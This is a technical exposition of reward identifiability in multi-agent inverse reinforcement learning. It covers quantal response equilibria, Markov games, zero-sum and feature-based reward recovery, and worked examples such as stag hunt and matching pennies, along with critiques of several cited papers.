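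In a *quantal response equilibrium* (QRE), each agent's policy is soft-optimal given the policies of the others. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) introduced the concept for one-shot games with players who choose according to noisy expected payoffs and expect everyone else to do the same. If the other hunter chooses the stag with probability p, then the stag is worth 3p and the hare 1 − p, so the odds of choosing the stag are exp((4p − 1)/λ) to 1. At λ = 1, the only equilibrium has both hunters choosing the stag with probability 0.94. The stag is then worth 2.76 more than the hare, which gives odds of about 16 to 1, matching the probability of 0.94.

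McKelvey and Palfrey proved that a QRE always exists. They also showed that, with softmax choices, the equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the noise goes to zero.

A *Markov game* is an MDP with several agents, in which the transitions and each agent's reward depend on everyone's actions. If agent 1 takes action a and agent 2 takes action b, the dynamics are P(s′|s,a,b) and agent 1's reward is r₁(s,a,b). With more than two agents, b stands for the combined actions of every agent except agent 1. The agents choose at the same time and independently, and each maximizes its own discounted reward plus λ times the entropy of its own policy. Each agent has exactly one soft-optimal reply to the others' policies, and this reply varies continuously with them. By Brouwer's theorem, the map from joint policies to joint replies therefore has a fixed point, so a QRE also exists here.

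Some papers define the equilibrium slightly differently. In *EvoQRE* (2026), a model of road traffic, agents apply the softmax rule to their expected returns under the equilibrium policies. If these returns leave out the entropy bonus, the formula for agent 1's reward gains a term, λγ times the expected entropy of its policy at the next state. The observer can compute this term, so the ambiguity stays the same.

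### The other agents as part of the environment

Suppose agent 2's policy π₂ stays fixed. Agent 1 picks its action before it knows b, so it responds only to averages over b:

r̄₁(s,a) = Σ_b π₂(b|s) r₁(s,a,b),

P̄(s′|s,a) = Σ_b π₂(b|s) P(s′|s,a,b).

These define an ordinary MDP, and in equilibrium agent 1's policy is soft-optimal in it. The single-agent theorem therefore gives

r̄₁(s,a) = λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γP̄v₁(s,a),

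where v₁ is any function of the state. Agent 2's averaged reward has the same form with its own function v₂, and the choice of one doesn't restrict the other. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same equation and conclude that without further assumptions an observer can identify only the averaged reward.

The equation for agent 1 requires agent 1 to be soft-optimal against the policy that agent 2 actually follows, but it doesn't require agent 2 to be optimal in any sense. Similarly, in an economic model with private shocks, Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, identify one firm's payoffs by treating its rivals' behaviour as an environment. The equation fails if agent 1 is wrong about agent 2's policy, just as the single-agent formula fails if the agent is wrong about the dynamics.

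Observing the equilibrium doesn't test the model either. Any two policies that give every action positive probability form a QRE for some pair of rewards, such as λ log π₁ and λ log π₂. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves a related result for experiments, in which the payoffs are known. If the noise can have any distribution, some QRE fits any behaviour in any one-shot game, and this remains true under strong restrictions on the noise.

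### What the average hides

Agent 1's reward has one entry for each state and each pair of actions. With 10 states and 3 actions for each agent, it has 90 entries. Agent 1's policy has 2 independent numbers per state, 20 in all, so 70 dimensions of the reward remain free. In the single-agent problem with 10 states and 3 actions, only 10 of the 30 dimensions would be free.

Two rewards r₁ that fit the same equilibrium can differ by any function of the form

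h(s) − γPh(s,a,b) + e(s,a,b), with Σ_b π₂(b|s) e(s,a,b) = 0 for every s and a.

The function h accounts for 10 of the free dimensions. The other 60 come from e, which has three entries and one constraint for each of the 30 combinations of s and a. The function e resembles S′-redistribution, with the other agent's action in place of the next state.

The term with h is potential shaping in the game itself. Whatever policy agent 2 follows, averaging over b turns this term into potential shaping in agent 1's MDP, so the term never changes agent 1's soft-optimal reply. Shaping one agent's reward or everyone's therefore leaves the set of QREs the same. Devlin and Kudenko proved the corresponding result for Nash equilibria in 2011. The function e, however, averages to zero only under the policy that the observer saw agent 2 follow.

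In a preprint of the same paper, Freihaut and Ramponi (2024) also compare equations with unknowns, but they miscount both. They give 2|S||A| − 2 independent equations from the two policies and (|S||A||B|)² unknown rewards, which would be 58 and 8,100 in this example. The two policies supply 40 numbers and the two reward functions have 180 entries, which leaves 140 free, or 70 for each agent. The preprint's conclusion that the problem is underdetermined is still correct.

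### When the other agent changes its policy

Suppose a second agent joins the two-state environment. At each step, agent 2 either keeps agent 1 company or stays away. It receives no reward for either action, so it takes each half the time, and its choice doesn't affect the transitions. Agent 1 again heads for B with probability 0.8, and the observer again assumes that agent 1's reward is 0 in A and doesn't depend on agent 1's own action. She can then conclude that agent 1's reward in B, averaged over agent 2's actions, is 1.54.

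She cannot tell how the reward in B depends on agent 2. Agent 1 may receive 1.54 whether or not it has company, 3.08 alone and 0 in company, or 0 alone and 3.08 in company. Suppose agent 2 then gets a bonus reward of ln 9 ≈ 2.20, either for keeping agent 1 company, so that it does so 90% of the time, or for staying away, so that it keeps agent 1 company only 10% of the time. The table shows how often agent 1 then heads for B.

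| Agent 1's reward in B | Company 10% of the time | Company 50% of the time | Company 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.08 alone, 0 in company | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 1.54 in any case | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0 alone, 3.08 in company | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

The environment's dynamics are the same throughout, and the observer has even assumed away the potential. The predictions differ only because of e.

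If agent 2's actions also affect the transitions, its new policy changes P̄ as well. An observer who reuses the old averaged reward r̄₁ then makes two mistakes, because its averages have the wrong weights and its shaping terms come from the old dynamics. The second mistake can occur even if agent 1's reward doesn't depend on b.

More data about the same pair of policies can't help. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a one-shot game in which a leader commits to a policy and a soft-optimal follower replies. The leader wants to infer the follower's reward to choose the best commitment. The paper constructs a game in which, if the leader uses any fixed policy while learning, no algorithm can guarantee a loss below a certain constant with probability greater than one half, however many replies it sees. If the leader varies its policy to provoke informative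 replies, the guaranteed loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds, up to logarithmic factors. Bergerault and colleagues test their method in a simulation where a ranger patrol learns what poachers want. In the table's example, agent 2 would have to change how often it keeps company to find out whether agent 1 likes company.

Liu and Lin calculate how much variation an observer needs to identify an unrestricted r₁(s,a,b) up to a constant. She needs at least two different transition laws, because one law always leaves potential shaping undetected. If agent 2 has |B| actions, she also needs to see agent 1 respond to at least

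(|S||B| − 1)/(|S| − 1)

different policies of agent 2, rounded up. That makes four policies with 10 states and 3 actions, and three in the two-state example. They show that these numbers are also sufficient if she chooses the laws and policies suitably.

Two policies are not enough in the two-state example, even though agent 2 has only two actions. Suppose agent 1 gets a bonus of 1 for company in either state. If agent 2 keeps company equally often in A and B, the bonus adds the same amount everywhere. Seeing how agent 1 responds when agent 2 keeps company 50% of the time and then 90% of the time would reveal the effect of company in B relative to A, but not this bonus. A third policy, under which agent 2 keeps company more often in B than in A, would reveal it.

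Identification in this sense may require far too much data. Liu and Lin show that if agent 2's policies are ten times closer together, the observer needs about a hundred times as much data to measure how agent 1's reward depends on agent 2. If the reward depends jointly on the actions of two rivals, she needs about ten thousand times as much.

They check how much variation there is in data on US airlines' decisions to serve routes. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 route-quarters in which both Southwest and American Airlines appeared, so the data contain little evidence about how American behaves when Southwest is not active. Even for the rival-dependent difference in payoffs that the data measure best, the interval of plausible values was 52.7 units of log odds wide. American's observed behaviour spanned only 8.9 units, and they estimate that narrowing the interval to that width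 would take about 35 times as much information.

Observing an agent in different groups is another source of variation. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) treats two groups as two environments, since each group induces different transitions for its members. If an agent cares only about its own reward and a rank condition holds, observing it in both groups identifies its reward up to a constant. If the agent also cares about the others' rewards, some ambiguity can remain.

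### Why a Nash equilibrium reveals less

A Nash equilibrium constrains each agent's reward through inequalities. If the hunters always choose the stag, the observer learns only that each likes the stag at least as much as the hare when the other chooses the stag. Each hunter's rewards when the other chooses the hare could be anything.

The 2024 preprint gives two reward tables that fit this observation. In the first, each hunter gets 2 if both choose the stag, −1 if both choose the hare and 0 otherwise. Hunting the stag is now better whatever the other hunter does, so both choosing the hare is no longer an equilibrium. In the second, each hunter gets 2 if both choose the stag and −10 if both choose the hare. If they choose differently, the one who hunts the hare gets 2 and the other gets −1. Both mismatched outcomes are Nash equilibria under this table, although in the true game either hunter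 could gain by switching.

Freihaut and Ramponi call the set of all rewards that fit an observed equilibrium the *feasible reward set*. They measure the error from picking a wrong member by the *Nash gap*, the most that any agent could gain, under the true rewards, by changing its own policy. They prove that a reward can fit the observed equilibrium exactly and still lead to new policies whose Nash gap is of order 1/(1 − γ). In their construction, the agents' first joint action sends them to one of three states, where they stay forever. Under the recovered reward, the wrong state may be an equilibrium outcome, and the agents then lose reward at every later step.

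One remedy would be to keep only the rewards under which every Nash equilibrium of the true game remains an equilibrium. This requires knowing all of those equilibria, and computing even one is intractable in general. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore use quantal response equilibria (QREs). In their simulations of simple games, rewards recovered from a QRE created no new pure Nash equilibria and correlated better with the true rewards than rewards recovered from a Nash equilibrium did.

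A QRE gives an equation where a pure Nash equilibrium gives an inequality, and the other agent's randomness brings every column of the reward table into that equation. Let x be a hunter's gain from choosing the stag when the other does too, and y its gain from choosing the hare when the other does. In the true game x = 3 and y = 1. At λ = 1 the observer learns that

0.94x − 0.06y = 2.76.

This is one equation in two unknowns. The equation still holds with y = −10 and x = 2.30, but the stag is then better whatever the other player does, as in the first table. With y = −50, x is about −0.2, and both mismatched outcomes become Nash equilibria. A single QRE therefore doesn't rule out the strange games, but it does make the second kind require much more extreme rewards.

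The preprint recovers x and y from a QRE by assuming that both hunters have the same reward table but different temperatures. (It lists the parameters as 0.5 and 1, but its probabilities match temperatures of 2 and 1.) The hunters then choose the stag with probabilities 0.78 and 0.89, which give two equations whose solution is x = 3 and y = 1. With equal temperatures, the two equations would be the same.

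### Does the equilibrium have to be unique?

Entropy regularization yields a unique equilibrium only under further conditions. Freihaut and Ramponi say that it always does, and that this removes the problem of which equilibrium the agents will play. At λ = 0.2, however, the two hunters have three QREs, in which each chooses the stag with probability 0.008, 0.17 or almost 1. The equilibrium is unique only when λ is above about 0.28.

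They cite a 2021 paper by Leonardos and co-authors, which proves that the equilibrium is unique in weighted zero-sum polymatrix games, networks of two-player games in which the players' gains and losses, suitably weighted, cancel out. The hunters' game is not of this type, because both hunters do best by cooperating. The equilibrium is also unique at a high enough temperature, because each agent's policy then depends so weakly on the others' that repeated replies converge to a single point. Little is settled beyond such cases, and *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Rationalizability* (2021) notes that researchers have not fully studied the conditions for uniqueness.

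The phrase "unique selection" in McKelvey and Palfrey's abstract refers to the limit as the noise disappears. One path of equilibria starts from uniformly random play at very high temperatures and, in generic games, leads to a single Nash equilibrium as λ falls to zero. For the hunters, that is the equilibrium in which both choose the stag. Other equilibria can exist alongside this path, as they do at λ = 0.2.

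An observer can infer rewards even when the equilibrium isn't unique, because the inversion formula requires only that each agent's policy be a soft-optimal reply to the other agents' observed policies. At λ = 0.2, any of the three equilibria gives a correct equation for x and y, and seeing two of them gives two equations. If the observer knows that hunters with the same rewards chose the stag with probability 0.008 in one village and 0.17 in another, she can solve for x = 3 and y = 1.

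She does need to know which records come from which equilibrium. If she pools equal amounts of data from hunters who almost never choose the stag and hunters who almost always do, the stag appears about half the time. If she then treats the pooled data as coming from a single equilibrium, she will infer that x and y are equal.

Multiple equilibria also make prediction harder. An observer who knew every agent's reward exactly could compute the QREs of a changed game, but might not know which one the agents would play.

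### Learning the rewards of several agents by adversarial training

Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend adversarial IRL to Markov games. They use a logistic stochastic best response equilibrium rather than a QRE. In this equilibrium, the agents take turns drawing a new action from a softmax over their own action values, given the current actions of the others, and the distribution of joint actions eventually settles. Yu et al. assume that the demonstrators' policies form a unique equilibrium of this kind and set λ = 1.

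This assumption would make the demonstrations more informative, because agent 1 reacts to each of agent 2's actions and not to an average. With 10 states and 3 actions each, the observer could read off 2 independent numbers for each state and each b, or 60 in total. That would leave 30 of the 90 entries free at each time step, instead of 70. But agents who choose at the same moment can't see each other's actions, so the model doesn't fit them literally. The settled distribution also matches the agents' softmax rules only approximately, unless those rules are consistent with one another, as they are when all agents share the same reward.

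The method trains one classifier per agent, whose score combines a learned reward g with a potential term, as in the single-agent version. The published algorithm trains each agent's policy on a g that depends only on the state and the agent's own action. This g can't represent how the reward varies with the other agents' actions, so it is closer to the averaged reward r̄₁. As in the single-agent case, the potential term doesn't identify the true reward when g may depend on the agent's own action.

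Yu and colleagues tested the method in three simulated tasks, using 200 demonstrated episodes of 50 steps each. In one, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks. The demonstrators' average return was −43.2, the learned policies reached −47.5, and random policies got −391.3. Policies from MA-GAIL, an earlier imitation method that doesn't learn a separate reward, got −52.8.

They also compared learned and true rewards along each trajectory. In a competitive task, where one agent tried to reach a target and another tried to keep it away, the correlation averaged 0.69 for the new method and 0.45 for MA-GAIL's classifier used as a reward. In the landmark task, the new method's correlation stayed high, while MA-GAIL's started high and fell during training, because its classifier's output approaches one half everywhere as the learned policies come to match the demonstrators'.

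The experiments show that the learned rewards rank whole trajectories roughly as the true rewards do. This is weaker than recovering r₁(s,a,b), since a reward can correlate well with the true one on play like the demonstrators' and still give wrong predictions of how an agent would respond to a different opponent. In the competitive task, Yu and colleagues played learned policies against the original demonstrators, but they did not retrain an agent on its learned reward against an opponent with a new policy, which would have tested this directly.

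## Can zero-sum or linear structure identify the players' rewards?

In a zero-sum game, agent 2's reward is the negative of agent 1's, so the observer has to infer only one reward table, and both agents' choices provide information about it. A single equilibrium still leaves most of that table undetermined. To narrow it down further, the observer must make another assumption, such as that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features.

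### The equations for one table

Take a one-shot game in which agent 1 chooses among m actions and agent 2 among n, and let r(a,b) be the amount that agent 2 pays agent 1. With a₀ and b₀ as the agents' reference actions, the softmax rule in a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) gives

Σ_b π₂(b) [r(a,b) − r(a₀,b)] = λ log( π₁(a)/π₁(a₀) ) for each a ≠ a₀,

Σₐ π₁(a) [r(a,b) − r(a,b₀)] = −λ log( π₂(b)/π₂(b₀) ) for each b ≠ b₀.

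The minus sign appears because agent 2 prefers small values of r. These are m + n − 2 independent linear equations in mn unknowns. If each agent has six actions, the policies give 10 equations, which leave 62 of the 72 reward entries free in a general game and 26 of the 36 in a zero-sum game.

If two tables fit the same policies, they differ by a constant plus a table whose rows each average to zero under agent 2's policy and whose columns each average to zero under agent 1's.

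The zero-sum assumption also ensures that the game has exactly one equilibrium when each agent has an entropy bonus. The observer therefore cannot pool records from different equilibria by mistake, as she could with the two hunters.

An observer cannot test the zero-sum assumption from one equilibrium, however. For any pair of policies, the reward table r(a,b) = λ log π₁(a) − λ log π₂(b) satisfies every equilibrium equation. For example, the hunters at λ = 1 want the same outcome, and each chose the stag with probability 0.94. An observer who assumed their game was zero-sum could conclude that a hunter who chases the stag while the other chases the hare gains 2.76 at the other's expense.

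### Matching pennies at any stake

Suppose each agent shows heads (H) or tails (T), and the observer sees both do so half the time. All the log odds are zero, so the equations reduce to

r(H,H) + r(H,T) = r(T,H) + r(T,T),

r(H,H) + r(T,H) = r(H,T) + r(T,T).

Subtracting one equation from the other gives r(H,T) = r(T,H), and then r(H,H) = r(T,T). The value shared by each pair remains undetermined.

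One game of this form is matching pennies, in which agent 2 pays x if the coins match and receives x if they don't. Every value of x fits the observed policies. The stake may be large or zero, or it may be negative, in which case agent 2 wants the coins to match. Knowing the temperature doesn't help identify x, because the temperature multiplies a logarithm that is zero.

The stake does affect what happens if the game changes. Suppose that agent 2 must now also pay 1 whenever agent 1 shows heads. At λ = 1, the new equilibrium is:

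| Stake x | Agent 1 shows heads | Agent 2 shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

When the stake is 5, agent 1 loses most of its incentive to play heads if agent 2 plays tails slightly more often than heads.

### Rewards built from known features

Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, assume that the observer knows d features φ₁(a,b), …, φ_d(a,b) and that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

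r(a,b) = θ₁φ₁(a,b) + … + θ_dφ_d(a,b).

The unknowns are now the d weights. In the equation for action a of agent 1, the coefficient of θ_k is the average change in feature k when agent 1 switches from a₀ to a. Agent 2's equations have the same form. Stacking both agents' equations gives a linear system Xθ = y with m + n − 2 rows and d columns.

Their condition for a unique answer is that X has rank d. If it does, at most one set of weights satisfies the system. Otherwise, some nonzero change in the weights leaves every equation unchanged, so infinitely many sets of weights fit. The condition requires at least d equations, so d ≤ m + n − 2, but having enough equations doesn't guarantee rank d.

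In matching pennies, let the only feature be 1 when the coins match and −1 when they don't, so that its weight is the stake. There are two equations for this one unknown, but at uniform play both coefficients are zero, so the rank is 0 and the equations don't determine the stake.

The condition holds once the side payment is in place. Add a feature for "agent 1 shows heads", with weight t, and use the play from the row with x = 1. The equations are

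−0.49x + t = 0.51 (from agent 1's choices),

0.50x = 0.50 (from agent 2's choices).

The solution is x = 1 and t = 1, so the observer recovers the stake and the side payment from one equilibrium. This works only because the side payment pushed agent 1 away from even odds. Whether the rank condition holds depends on how the agents play as well as on the features.

### When the weights are not unique

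If X has rank below d, the set of solutions to Xθ = y is unbounded. Liao and colleagues therefore assume a bound on the weights, ‖θ‖² ≤ M, and call the solutions within it the feasible set. For matching pennies with M = 4, this set contains every stake from −2 to 2, and these limits come entirely from the assumed bound. They also describe selecting the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Like the least-squares rule for a single agent, this choice is a convention, and for matching pennies it gives a stake of zero.

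With a finite sample of N games, the observer estimates the policies from observed frequencies, and sampling error can hide the problem. The frequencies are never exactly one half, so the estimated X has rank 1 and least squares returns a single stake. That stake is close to zero whatever the true stake is, because the errors in the two equations cancel to a first approximation.

The proposed remedy is to keep every θ that lies within the bound and has a squared misfit ‖Xθ − y‖², computed from the estimates, below a threshold κ proportional to 1/N. In the example with λ = 1, the misfit of a stake x averages about 8(x² + 1)/N. Liao and colleagues use a threshold of 1,000/N in their experiments, which would typically admit stakes between about −11 and 11, however large N is. The bound M = 4 then cuts the set to stakes between −2 and 2, so the ambiguity correctly remains in the answer.

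### From values to rewards in a Markov game

In a zero-sum Markov game with a finite horizon, each state at each time step is a one-shot game whose payoff table is the soft action value Q_t(s,a,b). The log-ratio equations hold for Q_t in place of r. The soft Bellman equation becomes

Q_t(s,a,b) = r_t(s,a,b) + γPV_{t+1}(s,a,b),

V_t(s) = Σ π₁(a|s)π₂(b|s)Q_t(s,a,b) + λH(π₁(·|s)) − λH(π₂(·|s)),

where the sum runs over both agents' actions, the policies are those at time t, and the value after the last step is zero. Unlike in the previous section, agent 1 also loses what agent 2 gains from randomizing. The change makes no difference in a one-shot game, because neither agent controls the other's entropy, but in a longer game it gives agent 1 a reason to avoid states where agent 2 will have room to randomize.

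The shaping freedom enters through the constant that the one-shot equations leave open. Add h_t(s) to every entry of the table for state s at time t. No policy changes, V_t(s) rises by h_t(s), and the reward changes by

h_t(s) − γPh_{t+1}(s,a,b).

This is shaping with a time-dependent potential. Agent 2's reward changes by the opposite amount, so one potential describes the change for both agents. The rest of the ambiguity consists of tables that average to zero in every row and column. These don't affect V_t, so they change only the reward at time t.

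To recover rewards, Liao and colleagues assume that the rewards, the transition probabilities and Q_t are all weighted sums of the same features φ(s,a,b). The procedure works backwards from the last step:

1. Estimate both policies from the frequency of each action in each state at each time.
2. Find the weights that approximately satisfy the log-ratio equations for all states together. These give Q_t.
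3. Compute V_t from Q_t and the estimated policies.
4. Estimate PV_{t+1} by regressing the value of the recorded next state on the features, with a small penalty on large coefficients.
5. Subtract, to get r_t = Q_t − γPV_{t+1}.

If the weights in step 2 are not unique, the observer applies the later steps to the whole feasible set. Liao and colleagues prove that the estimated set of rewards approaches the true one at a rate of about 1/√N, where N is the number of recorded episodes, if play reaches every state with some minimum probability at every step and the features are not redundant.

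The features remove shaping only if they can't represent it. A feature that depends on the state alone doesn't change when an agent switches actions, so its column in X is zero and the equations don't determine its weight. The paper's assumptions always leave at least one combination of weights undetermined. The transition probabilities from any (s,a,b) sum to 1, and if each is a weighted sum of the features, adding up the weights for all next states gives a weighted sum of the features that equals 1 everywhere. Adding these combined weights to θ_t raises Q_t by a constant and satisfies the same equations. The rank of X is therefore at most d − 1, so these Markov games can never meet the condition of rank d at every step, which Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeat in the extended version of the paper. At best, X has rank d − 1, which determines the reward at each step up to an added constant.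 The one-shot result is unaffected because it makes no assumption about transitions.

### The experiments

The extended version simulates two one-shot games at a temperature of 2, with sample sizes between 1,000 and 1,000,000 recorded plays and 100 repetitions per sample size. In the smaller game, the players have 4 and 6 actions, and the reward has two features with weights 0.8 and −0.6. Eight equations constrain the two weights. The errors in the weights and in the payoff table fall at close to 1/√N, where N is the number of recorded plays.

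In the larger game, both agents have six actions and the reward has six features. The estimated weights and payoffs don't converge to the true ones, but the equilibrium computed from them does approach the true equilibrium. Liao and colleagues present this as a case of partial identification. Ten equations would normally be enough to determine six weights, so the ambiguity must come from features whose average changes are linearly dependent at this equilibrium. The paper doesn't list the feature values, so readers can't check which features these are.

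Both versions of the paper include a Markov game with 4 states, 5 actions per agent and 6 steps. Its reward has 600 entries, and without further structure the two policies would leave 408 of them free. The simulated reward has two features, again weighted 0.8 and −0.6 at every step. The table gives average errors over 100 repetitions. The reward error is the square root of the summed squared errors in r_t. The policy error is the sum of the two agents' total variation distances, where each distance is half the sum of the absolute errors in the action probabilities.

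| Sample size | Reward error | Policy error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

Liao and colleagues conclude that the method is statistically consistent. Their results support this for the policies, whose error falls by a factor of 2.9 with ten times the data, close to the 3.2 that a 1/√N rate implies. The reward error falls by a factor of only 1.7. Between the last two rows it falls by 8%, where a 1/√N rate would give 29%. It may be levelling off above zero, as we would expect if the weights are not unique and the algorithm returns an arbitrary one of them.

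### What the equilibrium supplies and what the features supply

In the coin game with the side payment, equilibrium play gives two equations, one from each agent's choices. Agent 1's choices give only t − 0.49x = 0.51, which a stake of x = 0 and a side payment of t = 0.51 satisfy as well as the true values do. The zero-sum assumption lets the observer use agent 2's choices to find agent 1's stake. In a general game, agent 2's equation would involve a different reward table. Liao and colleagues name general-sum games as future work in their conference slides.

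The equilibrium doesn't determine the features, and different features give a different reward. Suppose the observer believes that the two coins affect the reward separately, with agent 2 paying agent 1 one amount whenever agent 1 shows heads and another whenever agent 2 does. The same equilibrium then implies payments of 0.51 and 0.50. This system also has full rank, so these values are unique, and they fit the equilibrium exactly. But if agent 2 switched to always showing heads, agent 1 would show heads with probability 0.95 under the matching-pennies reward and 0.62 under this one.

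The same list works for any one-shot game. If each agent has one feature for every action except its reference action, X is the identity matrix, and the rank condition holds however the agents play. The observer therefore always gets a unique reward that fits perfectly, and that reward implies that neither agent's best action depends on what the other does.

A shorter list of features can be tested because it may not fit the observed play. In the simulated game with 4 and 6 actions, two weights must satisfy eight equations, so most patterns of play would contradict the assumed features.
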